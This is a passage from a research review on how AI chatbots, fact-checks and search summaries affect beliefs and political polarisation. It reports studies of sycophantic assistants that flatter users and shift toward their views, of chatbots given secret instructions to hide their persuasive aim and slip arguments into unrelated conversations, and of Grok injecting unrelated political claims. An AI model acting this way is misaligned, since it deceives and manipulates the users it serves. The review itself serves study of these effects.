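| Feeling manipulated | +0.62 | 0.41 to 0.83 |
| Counterarguing | +0.49 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| Anger | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.17 |
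| Support for penalties against the campaign | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.51 |

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about GM food also knows that it is an AI.

Labels can have a larger effect when they reveal something new. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence only if the event in it happened, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the evidence, whereas an argument can be just as sound whether a person or an AI wrote it.

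The statement of intent made people argue back more but barely raised their anger, which stayed near the bottom of the scale, so this looks more like careful scrutiny than reactance. Arguing back may also have been reasonable, because a chatbot that has to defend a policy will find facts in its favour whether or not the policy is wise. But participants answered the questions about counterarguing and anger after reporting their final opinion, so the data can't show that counterarguing caused the smaller change in opinion.

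### Why disclosure mattered in one experiment and not another

In their conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues had also told some participants that an AI would try to change their minds. Disclosure made no detectable difference to the effect. The estimated reduction was 1.8 points, compared with 6.8 points in the British experiment.

Sample size explains part of the contrast. The British experiment had about 500 people in each group, several times as many as the conspiracy experiment. The conspiracy experiment was too small to rule out that the effect was halved, as it was in Britain. The 5-point gap between the two estimates is about the largest that chance alone would readily produce.

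The wording was very different too. Costello and colleagues disclosed the aim, whereas the British card quoted the instructions and revealed that the chatbot was supposed to conceal them. Learning of a hidden aim gives people a specific reason to distrust the chatbot. All the British participants knew that a campaign for the policy had sent the chatbot, so they could have guessed that it was meant to persuade them. This makes the concealment a likely cause of the large effect, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card only as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of its parts.

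The subject may also matter. People who discussed a conspiracy theory had given their own evidence for it, so they could judge whether the AI had answered it. They could also see the AI's aim as soon as it contradicted them. Judgments about a policy depend on values and on how someone weighs its drawbacks, so a one-sided selection of facts is harder to detect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated a negative effect of disclosing intent on all 60 policies, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual issues. But they chose policies on which an earlier experiment had found strong persuasion, and they included no conspiracy theories.

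Neither experiment shows how users would respond to a more ordinary instruction, such as the one in OpenAI's public Model Spec for its assistants to emphasise positions with strong scientific support. Someone who learned of this instruction might see an answer about GM food as a fair summary of the science, or as another attempt to change their mind.

### Hostility towards corrections that use Grok

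The apparent source of a correction may also affect how people treat whoever posts it. On the social network X, users can publicly ask Grok, X's AI assistant, to check a claim. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 replies that invoked Grok with 50 in which people corrected a false claim in their own words. The claims concerned elections, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections drew at least one personal attack, while none of the Grok corrections did.

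A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, although with only 50 cases, the true rate of attacks on Grok corrections could be as high as 7%. The bigger problem is that people chose whether to invoke Grok, and those who did may have been more polite or joined calmer discussions. Caramancion also counted posts that only asked Grok whether a claim was true, which is less confrontational than telling someone they're wrong, regardless of whether an AI or a person answers.

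The way he counted attacks may also have favoured Grok. He counted only insults aimed at the person who posted the correction, so he would have left out an angry reply about Grok's supposed bias. Every correction in the sample had at least one reply, but if Grok's own answer counted as a reply, some of these posts may have had no human response. The study didn't measure whether anyone believed the corrections, so fewer insults may mean that readers accepted Grok's answer, or just that they saw no point in insulting the person who had asked for it.

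## Whether AI answers push users further apart

X users who dislike Grok may dismiss a correction from it that other users accept. If this happens often, AI answers could widen the gap between political groups even while making people better informed on average. The divide over GM food, for example, could widen in three ways. The same answer, that the food is safe, might reassure one side and harden the other side's opposition. The two sides might use different assistants and get different answers. Or they might use the same assistant and each get answers that match what they already think.

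The strongest experimental evidence that AI answers could push users further apart involves assistants that agree with their users, and it comes mainly from experiments in which researchers told the assistant to agree. Americans choose different assistants according to their politics, but there is little evidence so far that this drives their beliefs apart. There is even less evidence that the same AI correction moves Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

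### The same correction for both parties

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied two events that could easily have split people by party, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They began each experiment within about a week of the event. Their main analyses covered 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy in the Trump case and 1,042 in the Kirk case.

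Participants described their theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. About half then talked to a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds. The others either read a list of 15 facts about the event or debated the AI on whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Confidence fell further after the conversation than in the cats-and-dogs group, by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points in the Kirk experiment (d = 0.38 and 0.37). It also fell further than after the list of facts, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. In seven of the Kirk conversations, the AI wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations reduced the sample to 1,035 but made no important difference to the results.

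Republicans started with stronger conspiracy beliefs, but Costello and colleagues found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the conversation reduced them. The estimated difference was close to zero in the Kirk experiment. The result was less clear in the Trump experiment (p = 0.076), which could have missed a real difference because it was small. Even then, a difference would not be backfire if belief fell in both parties.

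The AI replied to each person's own theory, so Democrats and Republicans may have heard quite different arguments. This makes the experiment an imperfect test of how two groups respond to the same answer. Some people may also have resisted by leaving. In the Trump experiment, 32 people in the debunking group quit before the end, compared with three in the cats-and-dogs group and none in the group that read the list. The researchers cautiously counted them as not having changed their minds, but we don't know whether the conversation made any of them more suspicious.

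A public fact-check shows everyone the same words. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann tested such labels on 1,450 Republicans, who scrolled through an imitation of Facebook in September 2025. They saw 17 posts, of which 12 endorsed misleading statements by Trump and five endorsed true ones. Hegemann randomly gave each post a label from independent fact-checkers, other users or AI, or no label at all. She recorded whether participants liked, shared or commented on each post.

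| Label on a misleading post | Change in engagement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Independent fact-checkers | −1.0 |
| Other users | −2.1 |
| AI | −2.3 |

The AI and user labels had statistically significant effects, but the effect of the fact-checkers' label could be due to chance. AI labels reduced engagement by 1.3 percentage points more than fact-checkers' labels did, and by about as much as labels from other users. The effects are all small. Participants engaged with 57.5% of unlabelled misleading posts, so an AI label prevented about one engagement in 25. Some of the remaining engagement may have been critical, since comments disagreeing with a post also counted as engagement.

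The experiment included no Democrats and didn't measure belief, so it can't show whether AI labels change the gap between the parties. But on average, Republicans didn't react badly to corrections of Trump, though one might expect them to. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than the alternatives, but she did not test this. She also cites a 2020 experiment in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false posts, so reactions may have changed as people got used to AI.

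### Different assistants for different users

On X, people can publicly ask Grok or Perplexity, an AI search assistant, to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers all 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

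This sorting can divide people's beliefs only if the bots give different answers. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called a claim true and the other called it false. They disagreed less sharply in the remaining third.

Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, as were professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people in earlier research. Disagreement between the bots therefore doesn't by itself mean that each takes its own users' side, and a Republican who chooses Grok can't rely on it to defend Republican posts.

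Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The bots did significantly worse, but the fact-checkers' disagreements suggest that many of these posts were hard to judge. Versions of Grok accessed through its API rather than on X agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Two people who "asked Grok" may therefore have used systems of different quality.

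Renault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Responses to Grok's fact-checks split by party when participants knew Grok had written them, but naming Perplexity caused no such split. This suggests that Grok's reputation divided people more than what it wrote did. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* similarly found that warnings of partisan bias weaken an AI's influence. The split doesn't necessarily mean that the fact-checks backfired in either party.

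Grok's reputation may not match its answers. In a study described in *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions as the most left-wing of any major model released by late summer 2025, and even Democrats thought that almost every model leaned left. In 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found instead that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, but that every major chatbot pulled people away from the most extreme positions.

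If Burn-Murdoch is right, people who use different assistants could still move closer together. Suppose a conservative at 85 on a 100-point scale uses an assistant that pulls users towards 60, while a liberal at 15 uses one that pulls them towards 40. Both would become more moderate, but they would still differ. However, his analysis tested what chatbots wrote, not whether users' beliefs changed, and UnHerd (2026) called it "at best, questionable" as social science.

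### Fact-checkers with a political slant

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* tested chatbots with a real political slant that users could see. Its 705 American participants rated their trust in political headlines, checked the headlines with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1, and rated them again. One version of the chatbot searched left-leaning outlets, and the other searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was instructed to reflect the matching ideology but also to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

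In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. In the second, 293 people chose one after seeing examples of its news sources. Most liberals (89%) and three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Used both chatbots | Chose a chatbot |
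|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True headline, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People were less easily persuaded to trust false headlines. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of these changes might have happened anyway, but that can't explain why trust rose after one verdict and fell after another.

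Participants listened to a chatbot from the other political side almost as readily as to one from their own. In the first experiment, however, correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust less when participants saw the chatbot as politically distant and the headline also favoured the other side. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

The left-leaning chatbot gave the correct verdict on roughly 90% of headlines, and the right-leaning one on 80% to 91%, depending on the experiment and whether the headlines were true. Because both had to consult fact-checkers, liberals and conservatives could choose different chatbots and usually get the same verdict. Chatbots that relied only on partisan news might have divided people more.

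One result from the second experiment hints at a wider gap. At the start, liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly in their trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After seeing correct verdicts from the chatbots they had chosen, conservatives trusted these headlines slightly less than liberals did. Across all pairs of one liberal and one conservative rating, the share in which the liberal's was higher exceeded the share in which the conservative's was higher by 17 percentage points. But trust rose in both groups, if unequally, so this wasn't a backfire effect. The gap may also have grown only slightly, since a small increase can be enough to make a difference statistically significant.

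AI fact-checking may also weaken a system that depends on agreement across political lines. X's Community Notes lets users attach corrections to posts, but a note needs support from people with a range of political views. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports on research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that the numbers of notes, contributors, requests and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch on X. They estimated the fall by projecting the trend from the previous three months, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. If Grok caused the fall, X may be replacing a check that opposing groups have to agree on with one that each group can choose for itself.

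### Assistants that agree with each user

The same assistant can give different answers to different users. Language models often show sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested whether this extends to politics by having simulated users with a range of political personas talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on who seemed to be asking. An assistant that does this could present the scientific consensus on vaccine safety as firm to one user and doubtful to another.

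Other tests found less consistent behaviour. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. OpenAI's GPT accommodated users of all kinds, while Google's Gemma almost always refused to take a position. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave centrist answers to liberals. Claude refused to take a position with most users and engaged more with conservatives, but did not accommodate them. In contrast, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users, even when right-leaning users defended the same position.

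An assistant that agrees with only one political side might not widen the gap between the two sides. If it agreed with left-leaning users and argued with right-leaning ones, and both groups listened, both would move left. To widen the gap, it would have to encourage each group in its own direction.

### Do agreeable assistants make views more extreme?

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested whether talking to AI chatbots makes people's views more extreme, in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm participants' views, told it to challenge those views, or gave it no special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third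 added models from Anthropic and Google.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.0 points, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. If people on both sides of an issue each moved 2.7 points towards their own end of a 100-point scale, the gap between them would grow by about 5.4 points. That is a modest effect from one short conversation, though it could matter if it built up over many.

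In the third experiment, some chatbots supported their position with facts, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views than challenging ones did, but only when both gave facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but didn't seem to make attitudes more extreme. Comparing agreeable and challenging chatbots doesn't show how much of the difference came from supportive facts hardening people's views and how much from opposing facts softening them.

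Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so users may not notice when an assistant gives them only one side. Flattery can make the agreement easier to spot. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, 224 people talked about self-driving cars with an assistant that either adapted to their opinion or stayed balanced. Adapting reduced reactance. It also increased trust when the assistant was neutral in tone, but reduced trust when it complimented users.

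People can also become surer of themselves outside politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on personal conflicts. Agreeable AI left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. But the experiments compared it with a less agreeable AI, so they don't show whether people would have been better off without AI. Song and colleagues found that five agreeing agents made views more extreme than three did, but the researchers had scripted those agents to agree.

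### Ordinary assistants compared with no AI

In Rathje and colleagues' work, the chatbot without special instructions didn't significantly increase extremity, contrary to their prediction. A larger study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found that ordinary sycophancy brought people closer together. Its 1,510 American participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, including how much to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation.

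Participants said which way they were leaning before making each decision. For some decisions, they then talked for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. For others, they talked with a version that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning, or had no conversation.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Yet compared with no conversation, it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The gap narrowed at least marginally significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and widened in one. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it detectably. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected AI advice to drive the decisions apart.

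An assistant can favour the user's side and still make users' decisions more alike, because it also raises points they hadn't considered. If 62% of considerations supported the user's leaning, the other 38% didn't, which may be far more opposition than the user would have thought of alone. In line with this, decisions converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations and stated more objective facts. The chatbot also made participants more accurate on questions with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

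This conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' results less than it seems to. In both projects, the more an assistant agreed with users, the less it moderated their views, and neither project found that an ordinary assistant pushed people further apart. They differ on whether an assistant instructed to agree does worse than no assistant. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were unfamiliar and paid a bonus for good decisions, so participants had a reason to look for information. Someone who has argued about gun control for years may already know the opposing case and gain more from fresh arguments for their own side.

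In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a member of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Here too, participants' own positions ended up about equally extreme whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed, and whichever party it claimed to belong to.

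Participants' feelings about the parties did change. The gap in warmth between their own party and the other one started at 47.5 points, and it shrank by 5.3 points more after talking to an agreeing opponent than after talking to an agreeing ally. Talking to a disagreeing ally shrank it by 3.1 points more than talking to an agreeing one, mainly by making people cooler towards their own side. Every group had a political conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the agreeing ally made anyone more hostile. But an assistant could clearly affect hostility between parties without changing anyone's opinion on an issue.

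### Seeing through the agreement

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI whose objective combines accuracy with pleasing the user. In the model, users who expect the AI to lean toward their political views correct for this and still learn from its answers, though less than they would from a neutral adviser, because the answers depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the lean mistake it for evidence, and their beliefs move further apart.

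Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more after the conversations than less frequent users, perhaps because they were better at discounting the AI's agreement. But people chose how often they used AI, so frequent users may differ in other ways too.

The model also predicts that an AI that tells users what they want to hear does the most damage when they currently believe something else. These experiments did not test that prediction. Someone who dislikes large seed companies might want to hear that GM food is dangerous but think it is probably safe. An assistant that picked up on the dislike could talk this person out of a correct belief. It would have less effect on someone already convinced of the danger.

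## Whether the effects last and occur in everyday use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part, chose what they would read or discuss, and asked about their beliefs a few minutes later. Someone using an assistant at home may never raise the subject, or may skim the answer or forget it within a week. Sceptics therefore think experiments overstate how much AI changes beliefs outside the laboratory.

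### Getting people to listen

A message can change someone's mind only if they receive it and accept it, and most experiments guarantee that they receive it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk with a chatbot outside an experiment. They ran an ad on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offering people $1 to talk with one. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. Assuming each conversation had the lasting effect found in their experiments, about 5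 percentage points, they estimate a gain of 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people who would see the ad.

Campaigns had similar trouble in the 2026 US midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes candidates who used chatbots to text voters because one system can hold thousands of conversations a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the targeted voters in one campaign replied, though 10% to 20% of those who replied continued for an hour or more. In the British political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, too, participants wrote seven messages on average, although they needed only two to be paid. Getting people to start a conversation seems to be harder than keeping them in it.

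Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with online video ads. This comparison strongly favours the chatbot because it assumes that a chatbot works as well in real life as in an experiment, while ads keep only 1% of their measured effect. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among 12 experts the researchers surveyed. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of the ads to about $7 per persuaded voter.

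Tadepalli also looked for signs of AI persuasion in the election results and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because people watched these ads rather than talking with an AI, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them.

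Tadepalli also argues that people who volunteer for a long conversation with an AI probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true of many policy questions, but participants in the conspiracy experiments started out about 82% confident in their theories. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, raises the separate problem that people may see a chatbot as more neutral when they meet it in a scientific study.

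### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. A company could give its chatbot similar instructions on purpose and make them harder to notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work.

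They built their own assistant, with web search and other features familiar from ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
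- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **Open persuasion (632 people).** Participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

Participants could talk about whatever they liked and earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. The table compares each kind of persuasion with no persuasion. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

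| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in attitudes (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no item about paying $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The effect of the hidden persuasion only just reached statistical significance, and the 1-point shift on the yes-or-no item could easily be due to chance.

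The control groups rule out several other explanations. News about basic income, or simply using an AI for three months, would have affected all the groups. The control and open-persuasion groups were treated the same until the final conversation, and their attitudes up to then were almost identical (a difference of 0.009 standard deviations). During the final survey, the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about autumn, so the novelty of the conversation can't explain the large effect. About 81% of each group completed the survey, so uneven dropout is an unlikely explanation.

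In a separate test with 1,000 people, the same two AI models were able to persuade, shifting views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation.

### Few openings and weak arguments

Basic income came up less often than the researchers had expected. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and some suggested questions about money to everyone's home screen. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention. Participants whom the chatbot tried to persuade to support basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those it tried to persuade to oppose it.

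The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to address other political subjects, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

But rarity explains only part of the result. About half of the group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If these people had moved as much as those in the open conversation, the group's average would have shifted by about 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations, five times the actual shift. Dividing the actual shift by 0.51 gives an effect of only about 0.07 standard deviations among people who received an argument.

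The arguments were also much weaker. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't seem to make up for this. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

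Timing somewhat exaggerates the difference between the open and hidden effects, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while a hidden argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had raised a topic in the 24 hours before that survey that gave the chatbot a chance to make its hidden argument, the shift was 0.10 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and who was included depended on the topics participants chose, so it is only weak evidence that the hidden effect faded.

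Participants in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them (both by about 0.12 standard deviations). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. The openly persuasive chatbot raised the rating for trying to persuade by 1.55 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more often or more forcefully to have much influence, and would then be easier to catch.

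A determined company might still persuade users more effectively than this experiment suggests. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the models to be more persuasive. They also told participants at the start that they might see persuasive information, which could have made some wary.

### How long the effects last

Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small. Other researchers have followed up with people after openly persuasive conversations. In the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the fall in conspiracy belief was about as large two months later. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition, and surveyed people again after five weeks. In a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, which PsyPost describes, chatbots argued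 for candidates in national elections. The table also includes two climate studies, one by Czarnek and colleagues and one by Hornsey and colleagues.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until the follow-up | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Two months | About all |
| Benefits for undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | 57% |
| Election candidates | Some weeks | About a third |
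| Specific reservations about climate change | One month | About 36% |
| General climate scepticism | Two weeks | None detectable |

The effects of human persuasion fade too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, while the effect of a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy fell from 0.35 to 0.20. Some of the decline may not be forgetting, because right after a persuasive conversation people can guess which answer the researchers want, and a few may give it.

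The lasting change in conspiracy beliefs is the exception. A specific reply to someone's own evidence may be easier to remember than a general argument, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the climate chatbots also replied to people's own doubts.

None of these conversations was designed to change what people think scientists believe. The closest evidence comes from a test Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. About 2,900 people then answered five questions, including whether scientists agree that social media is harmful.

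People who had used the one-sided chatbot were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media across the five questions combined. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, by which point it could be due to chance. The effect on perceived agreement among scientists faded more slowly, from 0.19 standard deviations lower at first to about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. The one-sided chatbot barely changed people's view of whether social media does more good than harm, and that change soon became undetectable.

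As with consensus messages, people changed their estimate of what scientists think more than their own overall judgement. The researchers hadn't registered this test in advance, and they measured perceived consensus with a single question. But most of the rise in perceived consensus also lasted a week in the first Polish vaccine experiment.

### Answers that people ask for

The weak effect on views of basic income may not carry over to factual questions that users raise on their own. Someone who asks an assistant whether GM food is safe has chosen the subject and wants an answer. The hidden-persuasion chatbot had to slip a sentence or two into a conversation about something else, and even the open one raised a subject that the researchers had picked. Basic income is also partly a question of values, whereas a user may reasonably expect an assistant to know what feeding trials of GM food have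 found.

The social media test gives this reply some support. The chatbot's aim was hidden there too, but social media was the main topic of the conversation. The immediate effect was about five times as large as that of hidden persuasion on basic income, though the comparison is loose because the topics and the timing of the surveys differed. These participants were also doing a paid task, so they hadn't really sought the answer either.

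Many people ask AI about contested subjects. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for information about elections, depending on how the question was asked. Such questions are still a small part of assistant use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of them, and politics, public policy or social issues of any kind in 5.75%. These figures don't cover all questions about health and science, so they can't show how often people ask about GM food, for example.

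Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. Factual questions may attract people who are less sure. A shopper who asks whether GM food is safe may not have made up their mind, although others will ask hoping to hear that they are right.

The answers people get in ordinary use also differ from those in persuasion experiments. Just before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions in their own accounts, with the assistant's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party (0.10 standard deviations), mostly in what they emphasised. When asked how to vote, ChatGPT made a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. Experiments in which a chatbot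 argues against the user may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of everyday answers, which seem to lean slightly towards the user's party. The project hasn't reported whether the answers changed anyone's views.

### AI summaries in search results

Many people get AI answers without opening an assistant. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear on many of its search pages, reach more than 2 billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). These users have asked a question, but they may have expected a list of websites.

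Summaries like these can change attitudes when researchers choose what people see. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had none. Both types moved attitudes in the direction they argued (d = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms), more than twice the effect of the 97% message on belief in human-caused climate change. Only the summaries about harms clearly changed support for policies (d = 0.23) or what people intended to do (d = 0.21). But participants hadn't typed the searches themselves, and a real summary that covered both benefits and harms would probably move people less.

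In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment on the real searches of 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that would normally produce an overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people whose overviews were hidden. PPC Land describes a revised version of the paper that puts the drop at 39.8%. Removing the overviews did not detectably change how satisfied people were with their searches.

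Users rarely check an AI summary against its sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed a month of browsing data from 900 Americans and found that they clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. In a large experiment described in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Citations may therefore make an answer more believable to people who never open them. Some people who don't click aren't relying too much on the summary, because simple facts such as a shop's opening hours don't need checking. *The Rise of AI Search* also reports two experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people needed for a task. When the AI was right, people were about as accurate as they were with ordinary search.

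Agarwal and Sen measured clicks and satisfaction, not whether people believed what they read. No field experiment appears to have measured people's beliefs after they read AI search summaries or assistants' answers to routine factual questions. Someone who reads a summary saying that GM food is safe might remember it for years or forget it within hours.
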